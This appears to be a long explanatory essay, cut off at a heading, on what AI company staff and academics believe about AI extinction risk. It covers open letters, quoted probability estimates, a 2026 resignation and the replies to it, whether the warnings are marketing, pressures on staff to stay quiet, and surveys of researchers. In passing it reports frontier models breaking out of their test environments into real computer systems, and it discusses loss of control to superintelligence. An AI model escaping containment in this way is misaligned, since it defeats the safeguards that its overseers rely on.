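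The AI workers did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, includes 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Musk's xAI was conspicuously absent.

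Meta's presence is a change from 2023, when none of its leaders signed, but its leadership had also changed since then. Dawn Song, now a Meta vice president, had signed the extinction statement as a professor at Berkeley. Meta may have hired people who were already worried, without anyone there changing their mind.

#### How large a share of staff signed

This is the only one of the statements with a rough estimate of how many people could have signed. Andrew Trask, quoted by thezvi, divided the number of signatures from each company on the first evening by its headcount on LinkedIn, and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI, 1.9% for Google DeepMind and about 4% overall.

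The 4% who signed are a lower limit on support among staff, and actual support could be much higher. The statement had been public for less than a day, many employees may not have seen it, and the headcounts presumably include sales and office staff, so the other 96% did not necessarily disagree. But the list alone does not show what most employees of these companies think.

Signing was also less risky than it might seem. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with the chief executive. Still, 267 of the 1,134 people on the first day's list, almost a quarter, did not give their names. The list doesn't include their reasons, but some employees evidently preferred to stay anonymous even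 though their employer supported the statement.

#### What the signatories hoped to achieve

John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He wanted common knowledge to make it easier to act, while the center's aim had been to make it easier to speak.

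Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, argued in his comment on the statement that two companies might keep racing even if both would prefer to slow down together, because each believes that the other is determined to race. Each then takes the other's speed as proof that it was right. That belief becomes harder to maintain if hundreds of employees at both companies say publicly that they may need to slow down. Klingner extended the argument to China.

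But common knowledge is enough only if each company would rather slow down than win. Axios describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a company is better off racing whatever its rivals do. Public agreement can't solve that problem, because each company would still be tempted to promise restraint and then race. This is a good reason for the signatories to have also asked for technical tools and government help, since a company risks less by slowing down if it can verify that its rivals are doing the same.

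#### Different beliefs behind the same text

On the first day, 70 signatories left public comments, and their views varied widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said people must coordinate "to survive". Michael Tontchev, who leads work on safety tests at Meta, compared facing a rogue superintelligence to playing chess against one and wrote, "You will just lose." Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought trying to pace AI could do more harm than good, and signed so that any attempt would at least be well planned.

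Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the text was "softpedaling". He said a reader could take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, as OpenAI's had done that month, while a signatory might mean the end of humanity. thezvi, who also fears extinction, agreed that the phrase was ambiguous but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and right, because a blunter text would have lost many signatures.

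Some signatories hold strong opinions despite the mild wording. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger both signed in July, and their posts about extinction caused a public uproar that September.

### What a signature commits a person to

The four texts differ in what a person has to believe to sign them sincerely.

| Text | What a sincere signatory accepts | What the signatory can still doubt |
|---|---|---|
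| Pause letter, March 2023 | Companies should stop training models beyond GPT-4 for six months | That AI could cause extinction |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Reducing the risk of extinction deserves priority worldwide | That extinction is likely, or that AI should slow down |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody should build superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | That it would otherwise kill everyone |
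| Company staff, July 2026 | AI may outrun human control, and governments should prepare tools to pace it | That losing control would mean extinction, or that anyone should slow down now |

Only the May 2023 statement is directly about extinction, and people who signed it agreed that reducing the risk should be "a global priority" without committing to any particular probability. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it as sincerely as someone who puts it at 50%, just as people can support preparing for nuclear war without expecting one. So Altman did not contradict the statement when he said six months later that he didn't expect extinction.

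A signature on the 2023 statement is good evidence that a person doesn't dismiss the risk of human extinction from AI, but not of how large they think the risk is. Even the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament could have signed, since they thought extinction from AI was very unlikely but still wanted more work on preventing it.

People who disagree about extinction risk can sign the same statement if it is about something else. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about. The signatories include Soares, but also Steven Pinker, who considers most doom scenarios preposterous, and Gary Marcus and Thomas Dietterich, who have both objected to talk of AI doom. They could all sign because the text repeats Anthropic's warning without endorsing it. Describing the signatories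 as "experts alarmed about AI" would be accurate for some but wrong for others.

### Estimates by leading figures

A few well-known people have gone further than a signature and given a number. These are some of the most quoted estimates:

| Person | Date | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Late 2024 | AI wipes out humanity | Within 30 years | 10–20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Early 2025 | AI takes control from humans | "Eventually" | 10–20% |
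| Geoffrey Hinton | August 2025 | AI wipes out humanity | Not given | 10–20% |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given | 25% |
| Elon Musk | Reported in 2026 | "P(doom)" | Not given | About 20% |
| Yoshua Bengio | October 2025 | "Significant risks" | Within a few years for the AI systems, not given for the harm | No number |

Hinton's figures come, in order, from Madhyamam's *AI could pose an existential threat*, TechSpot, and Digital Watch's *Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could destroy humanity*. He gave the same range for AI taking control and for human extinction, although AI could take control without killing everyone. The two probabilities could be equal only if he thought losing control would almost certainly mean extinction. The one with a 30-year limit should also normally be lower than the one without.

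Hinton would probably not defend his 10–20% estimate as precise. He told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). He seems to use the figure to convey that the danger is serious and that he doesn't know how serious.

These estimates shouldn't be averaged into a single expert opinion, because people with identical beliefs can give very different numbers when they are asked different questions. For example, three scientists might all think there is a 24% chance that AI will eventually take control from humans, that half of those cases would end in extinction, and that a quarter of the extinctions would happen within 30 years. If the first is asked about loss of control, the second about extinction, and the third about extinction within 30 years, they will answer 24%, 12% and 3%. They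 would appear to disagree, and the average of their answers, 13%, would not answer any of the three questions.

Similar estimates can also refer to different outcomes. Amodei's 25% and Musk's 20% look close, but "really, really badly" might include a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power, while "doom" usually suggests something closer to extinction. And no one can use a statement without a number to include Bengio, one of the most prominent people to warn about AI, in an average.

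An average of published estimates can leave out sceptics who don't give a number. Axios reports that Yann LeCun called any estimate a wild guess and said doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The average would exclude him but include Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist who puts the probability at 99.99%.

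## What AI company staff say in public and in private

Two people who signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 gave their own opinions of the extinction risk that September, and these were much blunter than the statement itself.

### The posts of September 2026

Over the summer, models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and into real computer systems. On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

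Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he said OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He said Anthropic's staff had, but kept racing because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He thought both companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, but he did not say it was fake, as *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out.

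Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces Coxon's third post, in which he wrote of an earnest belief among the people building AI that it could kill everyone before the decade is out. His "could" is compatible with any probability above zero. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose their words for the press to "sound sensible", and said he had heard the same people express fear in private. But he named nobody and gave no examples, so readers can't compare their public and private statements.

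Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within an hour and a half. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, adding that he and his colleagues sincerely believed AI "could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He also said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Hubinger was quoting the post about what people in the industry believe, so he was not necessarily agreeing that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly.

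Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with the 10% that the median researcher gave in one of AI Impacts' surveys. The two are further apart than they look, because the survey question had no deadline and included permanent disempowerment, while Hubinger was talking about everyone dying within ten years. He is also far more worried than the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, who gave extinction a 3% chance by 2100.

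Other staff responded over the next two days. Later in the month, some current and former employees recorded videos for frominside.ai, a project of the non-profit Palisade Research. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* describes the project. The table gives some of the statements.

| Person | Connection | Statement |
|---|---|---|
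| Samuel Marks | Leads a safety team at Anthropic | Developers believe AI could cause extinction, and senior staff are more concerned than junior staff |
| Anna Wang | Anthropic, formerly Google DeepMind | Coxon's view is "a common sentiment amongst my peers" |
| Drake Thomas | Anthropic | Would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of survival |
| Alex Turner | Left Google DeepMind in June 2026 | Many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone |
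| Jason Wolfe | OpenAI | Unsure about "literal extinction", but thinks humanity will need luck at the current pace |
| Paul Christiano | Joined OpenAI's board that week | Expects permanent loss of control if superintelligence arrives without better alignment |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | At least a 10% chance of extinction, which he called "ridiculously high" |
| Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe | OpenAI | "Anybody's guess" whether AI cures cancer, takes every job or kills everyone |

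Some of them agreed only in part. Wolfe worried about several ways AI could go badly but gave no probability of extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Axios quotes him as adding that "most people could die" if that happened, which falls short of extinction. Coxon was more measured in an interview than in his posts. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but expected competitive pressure to make companies cut corners.

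The companies' official responses were much blander than their employees' posts. Anthropic told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", and OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then went further than his company. On 12 September he published an essay calling on the industry to pace its progress, and the next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the essay.

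Coxon and Amodei still disagreed about the remedy. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official rejected the warning as a doom loop.

### A lifted silence, or marketing before a share offering

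The blogger thezvi called the replies to Coxon a *preference cascade*. In a cascade, people start to voice an opinion they have been hiding once somebody else does, and each new voice makes it safer for the next person. Suppose ten engineers are privately worried. One will speak up if one other person has, another if two have, and so on. A single resignation can then lead all ten to speak within a day, although nobody has changed their mind.

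If that is what happened, the same fears should have been common in private before September. People with nothing to sell should have expressed them too, and some of the posts should have displeased the speakers' employers.

Axios reports, however, that many people saw Hubinger's post as either a communications blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Anthropic was then weeks away from the date it had reportedly chosen for its first sale of shares to the public (IPO). Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really saying that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. If the warnings are marketing, we would expect them to become more frequent when a company needs money. We would also expect the company to help spread them and to offer assurances that it has the danger under control.

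The timing fits the marketing theory, as do some financial analysts' remarks in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (Peck, 2026). Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said of the attention, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow." He reasoned that if AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments will have to buy more of it to defend themselves. But Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the ratings agency S&P, said that the end of civilisation doesn't usually come up in meetings, which suggests it is a poor sales pitch to investors. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, reported a fear that the talk would backfire by prompting the White House to take a stake in the company. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* also describes the episode as a possible complication for the IPO.

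Lobbying is better evidence for the cynical view. Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. A company that wanted to seem powerful without accepting any limits would behave like this, but so would a company whose scientists are afraid and whose lobbyists serve its financial interests.

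The staff's actual statements are harder to explain as marketing. Hubinger told potential customers and investors that his employer had no plan for the most important safety problem in its business. Some of the people who agreed with Coxon worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and had no reason to help a rival sell its shares. Coxon says he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" Anthropic's value because he left two months before any of his shares in the company would have become his to keep. He still owns shares in OpenAI, though, and would benefit if his posts made AI in general look more valuable.

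People outside the companies share the fear. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports the results of AI Impacts' delayed 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, slightly more than in 2023 on most versions of the question. Alexander concludes that the corporate-plot theories are "clearly false". His evidence shows that many people with no shares to promote hold the belief, but a company can still use a sincere belief to its advantage.

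Anthropic also planned to tell prospective shareholders that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Reuters reported in late September. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is unlikely to be advertising. But lawyers include remote risks too, so it is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic's managers think extinction is.

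The alarm has not obviously strengthened Anthropic's reputation for safety, if that was its purpose. In November the Center for AI Safety signed the MisAnthropic Statement, and its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) called Anthropic's attempt to build self-improving AI "reckless". *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that by the end of November Anthropic was a public company worth $1 trillion and was losing allies in the safety movement that had helped to create it. Reports in September had suggested a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, but many other things affect a share price, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of the warnings.

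The theory of a lifted silence also has weaknesses, because people at AI companies had already spoken publicly. Amodei had given his 25% the year before, more than 1,300 employees had signed the July statement, and Jan Leike had resigned from OpenAI in 2024 saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The size of the audience changed most. Leike's post had about 6 million views, while Coxon's had 169 million within five days. The launch was also planned. Paddo notes that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, so he must have given the newspaper advance notice. That is ordinary publicity for someone with a message, and there is no sign that Anthropic arranged it.

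The evidence strongly suggests that these employees were not pretending to be afraid. It is much weaker against a milder version of the marketing theory, in which the employees are sincere and their employers tolerate what they say because it does the business little harm and may even help it. Coxon's charge that senior people soften their language is also plausible. Anthropic's statement to CBS and Hubinger's post came from the same company in the same week, but only one mentioned that everyone might die.

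### What researchers say off the record

Conversations from before the uproar, with people who did not expect to be quoted, would be better evidence of private opinions. The journalist Jasmine Sun has had many such conversations. She goes to the AI industry's parties and conferences in San Francisco, and asks researchers at frontier companies, both friends and strangers, to talk off the record for an hour about how they see the future. She described the results to Zershaaneh Qureshi in a podcast interview recorded on 4 June 2026, three months before Coxon resigned.

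Sun asked the researchers what they would advise an ordinary 17-year-old who gets Bs at school. Almost all of them, whatever their politics or opinions about AI, said they had no idea. They thought it was a scary time and that few jobs would be left. Sun calls this a "quiet consensus" that many people will soon lose their jobs. The account of her findings makes a weaker claim about extinction, which is that some researchers see a chance that their technology will kill everyone. Their reasons for building it anyway included optimism, a belief that AI is coming whatever they do, and a wish to secure their own future.

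A few influential people told Sun things they would be unlikely to say to a reporter on the record. One complained that everyone at a conference was worried about what would happen to humans, while he feared that "the monkeys" (humans) would still be in charge. Another was more interested in what AI systems would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to people next year. Sun does not think this attitude is common inside the companies. But people who hold it might well appear relaxed in public, and a listener could easily conclude that they don't believe in the risk when they are actually indifferent to it.

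The researchers were gloomy in these conversations even though nobody was trying to sell shares. This only roughly supports Coxon's account of private fear, because Sun's clearest finding was about jobs. Sun also can't publish the interviews, so readers have to rely on her memory and judgement.

### Pressures to keep quiet

The clearest case of a company restricting what its staff could say became public in May 2024, when Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than their savings. Daniel Kokotajlo left that spring because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He refused to sign, and expected this to cost him about 85% of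 his family's wealth.

Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Within days, the company told former employees that it would not enforce the terms. Until then, a lack of criticism from former employees gave almost no evidence of what they thought.

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that the risks included a loss of control that could result in human extinction, and asked companies for four commitments:

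- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to punish staff who go public after other channels have failed

Six of the thirteen stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name, and he stated his 10% estimate on video two years later.

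#### The law in 2026

The letter also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and building a dangerous AI system was not a crime. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, fills part of this gap. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for reporting anonymously.

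The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and only when they report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. A pretraining researcher who posts on X would probably meet neither condition. In the European Union, the general whistleblower directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025 that would protect AI workers throughout the United States.

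Even a strong whistleblower law would do little for someone who only wants to say "I think there is a 10% chance that we all die". Such laws are designed for people with evidence of specific wrongdoing, and this statement is an opinion.

#### Money, press rules and loyalty

Most employees have more ordinary reasons to be careful about what they say. Companies usually let only a few people speak for them, which is presumably why Marks and Wang both wrote that they were posting in a personal capacity. US securities law also limits how a company can promote itself between filing for a share offering and selling the shares. Anthropic had filed in June, so its lawyers had good reason to prefer a restrained statement in September.

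Shares can keep people quiet without any special agreement. Mills says Anthropic's staff have to stay for six months before their first shares vest, and notes that people who resigned earlier from other companies had presumably waited for theirs. An employee who fears for humanity might reasonably wait until the next vesting date before speaking out. Thomas wrote that he and many of his colleagues would give up their shares for a slightly better chance of survival, but hardly any of them have had to do so.

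Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google shows that loyalty can have the same effect. He left in May 2023, aged 75, after ten years at the company. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", though his age was also a reason, and he added that Google had acted very responsibly. He signed the extinction statement within a month of leaving. Few scientists were better placed than Hinton to ignore an employer's interests, so a junior engineer with a mortgage is probably more cautious.

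Sun says that "doomer" has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, suggesting a pessimist with no initiative who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution. Start-ups win admiration by boasting of the opposite attitude, for example by promising to automate all human labour. She thinks this steers ambitious young people away from careful work, although technical safety research suffers less because pioneers such as Hinton have made it respectable. Employees in the Palisade videos similarly complained that their companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution.

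### Pressures to sound the alarm

In some parts of the industry, fear of extinction is the respectable opinion. The frontier-company researchers Field's team interviewed in 2025 said colleagues and managers encouraged regular conversations about AI improving itself. An Anthropic employee who agreed with Coxon in September 2026 was also largely agreeing with the company's head of alignment science and its chief executive. Paddo observes that nobody senior said Coxon was wrong. Nobody senior may have thought so, or the few who did may have preferred not to argue with their boss in front of millions of people.

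Hiring strengthens the agreement, because researchers who fear AI are more likely to apply to a company that says it shares the fear. Skilled researchers are so scarce that attracting them this way is a real commercial advantage. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) recalls that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and that the company has since presented itself as more safety-minded than its rivals. This hiring pattern could also explain Marks's remark that senior employees are the most concerned. At a company founded by worried people, the longest-serving staff would be more worried than recent recruits even if nobody learned anything alarming on the job.

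Many of the people who spoke out work on AI safety or did until recently, including Hubinger, Marks, Turner, Nanda and Ceron Uribe. People who already worry about AI are more likely to choose this work, and safety teams' budgets depend on other people taking the danger seriously. These sources of bias apply less to Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable.

Attention may also affect which views staff share publicly. Hubinger's post, with its exclamation mark and 10% figure, had 40.2 million views when Zeteo copied it. Wolfe's more hesitant reply had 506,000, about one eightieth as many. Hubinger is more senior and posted three hours earlier, so bluntness was not the only reason for the gap. Still, anyone who compared the two would conclude that a frightening number gets more attention than an honest "I don't know", and people who would have written a post like Wolfe's may not have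 bothered.

The commercial value of seeming powerful affects employees too. Someone who believes their work might end the world also believes it is among the most important work anyone has ever done, which is flattering as well as frightening. This is the strongest part of Jacobin's case, because it doesn't require anyone to conspire or lie. It is also nearly impossible to test, and the same suspicion would apply to anyone who works on something important, including people who really have found a danger. Sun says that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it is "just marketing", and that this question has become a bias of its own. To answer it, she checks whether academics, officials and independent experts agree with the companies.

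### What an anonymous survey of staff would add

This evidence doesn't show what share of staff take extinction seriously. If ten of a company's 5,000 employees post that they are afraid, the total number who are afraid could be 50 or 4,000. Sun's interviews have the same limitation, because she spoke to people she knew or could reach who were willing to talk. Wang's "common sentiment amongst my peers" describes the people Wang talks to, and someone in another department might honestly report the opposite.

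An anonymous survey could measure the share directly. An outside organisation would need to run it and promise that no employer would see individual answers, and the survey would need a much higher response rate than the 15% AI Impacts achieved in 2023. It should ask separately about extinction and permanent disempowerment, and specify a date by which each would happen. It should also record each person's seniority, team and years at the company. Those details would make it easy to check Marks's claim about senior staff and whether the concern is mostly confined to safety teams.

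Two more questions would test whether people are hiding their opinions. The survey could ask employees to guess what share of their colleagues give extinction at least a 10% chance. If the true share were 40% and the average guess were 15%, employees would be underestimating how many colleagues hold that view, which is called pluralistic ignorance. If the average guess were 70%, the most outspoken people would have made the fear seem more common than it is. The survey could also ask employees whether they had ever held back an opinion about the risk, at work or in public, and whether that opinion was that the risk is high or low.

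Some employees might not trust the promise of anonymity. A *list experiment* gets around this. The surveyors show half of the staff four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a fifth, "There is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction." If the first half agree with 1.8 statements on average and the second half with 2.2, the difference of 0.4 means that about 40% accept the fifth statement, yet hardly anyone has revealed their own answer. If only 25% had agreed when asked openly, about 15% of the staff would be concealing their concern, whereas if 55% had, some would be exaggerating it. The method needs many participants, since even with 500 people in each half the estimate could easily be wrong by 12 percentage points, but the largest AI companies employ enough people to try it.

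## Reputation and conformity among academic researchers

University researchers' careers depend on other academics, who review their papers, judge their grant applications and decide whether to hire them. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) gives the example of a young researcher who avoids a topic she thinks is important because she expects reviewers not to value it. For a long time, human extinction was such a topic in AI departments. But since about 2015, donors who fear extinction have paid for research at universities, so some academics may now have a reason to sound more worried than they are.

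### How the subject became disreputable

Some of the earliest warnings came from eminent scientists. Alan Turing thought people should expect machines to take control, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that "the dominance of the machine" was coming nearer as machines improved, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*.

AI researchers then made promises they could not keep, and funders cut their support in the 1970s and again around 1990. People in the field call these periods AI winters. Michael and colleagues found that in 2022, 30% of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, expected another winter within ten years, with funding and jobs falling by at least half. 62% expected one within thirty years. Researchers with that history have good reason to distrust grand claims about machines that surpass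 humans, whether hopeful or frightening.

David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, argues in *Facing AI extinction*, his April 2023 essay in New Scientist, that the main reasons researchers dismiss the risk of extinction are "cultural and historical". By 2012, he writes, several waves of hype had come to nothing, and most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They worked instead on narrower tasks, such as autonomous driving.

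Krueger knew the arguments for extinction risk but assumed that researchers must have good reasons not to worry. He changed his mind after ten years in the field. If many of his colleagues made the same assumption about each other, they could have stayed silent about the risk for years without anyone examining the arguments.

He also thinks researchers often dismiss the concern because no safe experiment can establish whether an AI system will kill everyone. Scientists are right to be wary of claims they can't test, but the claim that such a system would be safe is just as hard to test.

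When the warnings returned, they came mostly from outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about 25 years ago. Many prominent safety researchers say his writings, including a work of Harry Potter fan fiction, drew them into the field. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how you would feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

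Safety researchers made this worse by publishing much of their work on LessWrong, a web forum that also hosted posts about transhumanism. Krueger warned its users that some established academics placed them at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know almost nothing but are very confident. When he asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary machine-learning venues, some said they didn't know how to write such papers, and others said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. An academic who had never seen the argument in a peer-reviewed paper could reasonably doubt that it was serious.

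The similarity to science fiction also made the subject easy to laugh at. Krueger's essay opens with the White House press secretary laughing when asked whether it is crazy to worry that "literally everyone on Earth will die". AI scientists could discuss less cinematic dangers without embarrassment. TechRadar's *Experts warn that AI is an extinction level threat* (2023) describes a 2009 meeting in Monterey Bay, California, where their main concerns were computer viruses, drones that kill autonomously, and machines that simulate empathy.

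#### Academics who reject the argument

An obvious weakness of Krueger's explanation is that anyone who finds an argument convincing will be tempted to attribute other people's disagreement to their culture rather than their reasons. Many academics do give reasons for disagreeing. On the day the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement, the philosopher Seth Lazar and two computer scientists replied with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Narayanan and Howard, 2023). They accept that recent advances bring new risks, but question whether extinction is among the most important and urgent problems humanity faces.

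Matt Duckham, a professor at RMIT University in Australia, was harsher. In RMIT's *Claiming AI can lead to human extinction is an overreaction*, he called the comparison with war and pandemics "simply absurd", on the grounds that the technology consists of statistical models. This is a weak argument, because a statistical model can still do harm if people connect it to something important. He also expected the signatories to look back on the statement "sheepishly", which concerns their reputations rather than AI.

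#### How much has changed

The stigma has weakened. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) describes AI safety as a young field with no conference of its own, though workshops on it had become regular at the main AI conferences. By late 2025, Saphra called it a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, had risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer.

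In interviews by Field's team in 2025, one academic still thought that anyone who talked about an intelligence explosion at a university risked ridicule. Technical work on alignment seems to have become respectable faster than talk about the catastrophe that its founders wanted to prevent.

### Whether researchers misjudged their colleagues

If fear of ridicule had kept a worried majority quiet, we would expect researchers to have underestimated how many of their colleagues were worried. The NLP Community Metasurvey, which Michael and colleagues ran in May and June 2022, tested this by asking researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements, and then what share of their colleagues they thought would agree.

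The team aimed to survey people who had published at least two papers in the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of the 6,323 it counted, 327 responded, or about 5%. Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. There was no neutral option, but they could decline to take a side, and the percentages leave out those who did. They made their guesses by choosing one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and the team counted each guess as the midpoint of its range.

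One statement was that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed, and the average guess was that 37% would.

| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| AGI's benefits and risks should be a significant priority for the field | 58% | 56% |
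| Recent large models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation could plausibly change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| Linguistics or cognitive science will inspire one of the five most cited systems of 2030 | 61% | 42% |
| Scaling up existing methods will solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |

This is evidence against pluralistic ignorance about catastrophe. There was no hidden majority, since 64% disagreed with the statement, and respondents' average guess at the size of the minority was almost exactly right. The method could detect a hidden majority, because it revealed one on a less dramatic subject. Most respondents expected ideas from linguistics or cognitive science to inspire a leading system by 2030, but on average they guessed that most of their colleagues did not. They also greatly overestimated their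 colleagues' confidence in scaling.

But an accurate average can hide many wrong guesses. Suppose ten researchers guess what percentage of their colleagues share a concern. Four guess 0–20%, two guess 20–40%, one guesses 40–60%, two guess 60–80% and one guesses 80–100%. The average is 38%. If that is also the true figure, only two of the ten chose the right range, and four think that hardly anyone shares the concern. For a statement about government regulation, the average guess of 35% was fairly close to the true figure of 41%, yet 31% of respondents chose the lowest range. A worried researcher who believes she is nearly alone will keep quiet even if her colleagues' guesses are right on average.

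#### What the 36% means

The 64% who disagreed are some of the best survey evidence that researchers dismiss the risk, because they rejected even the word "plausible". But the word is vague, as a reader of *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a summary by one of the survey's organisers, pointed out. Some people might call anything above 1% plausible, and others anything that isn't completely impossible. Someone who puts the chance at 5%, the median answer in AI Impacts' survey that year, could honestly have answered either way.

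Several respondents told the team that they would have agreed to something milder than "all-out nuclear war". Others objected that AI systems don't make decisions, because people choose the training data and decide where to use the systems. Some of those who agreed had in mind software that fails in an unfamiliar situation and launches weapons, rather than superintelligence.

Agreement was higher among women (46%) and people from under-represented minorities (53%). Michael and colleagues suggest that the harm technology already does to these groups may have made them more pessimistic about future technology. If so, some of the 36% who agreed did so because of present harms, which critics of extinction talk usually emphasise.

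The sample has clear biases. Over a third of respondents found the survey through Twitter, 58% were in the United States, and few were in Asia. Twitter users may also know each other's opinions better than other researchers do, which would make the guesses look too accurate.

The survey took place about five months before ChatGPT's release, and the field has changed a great deal since then. No later survey of AI researchers, including Field's, seems to have collected participants' guesses about their colleagues' views on catastrophe.

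### Whether being named changes the answer

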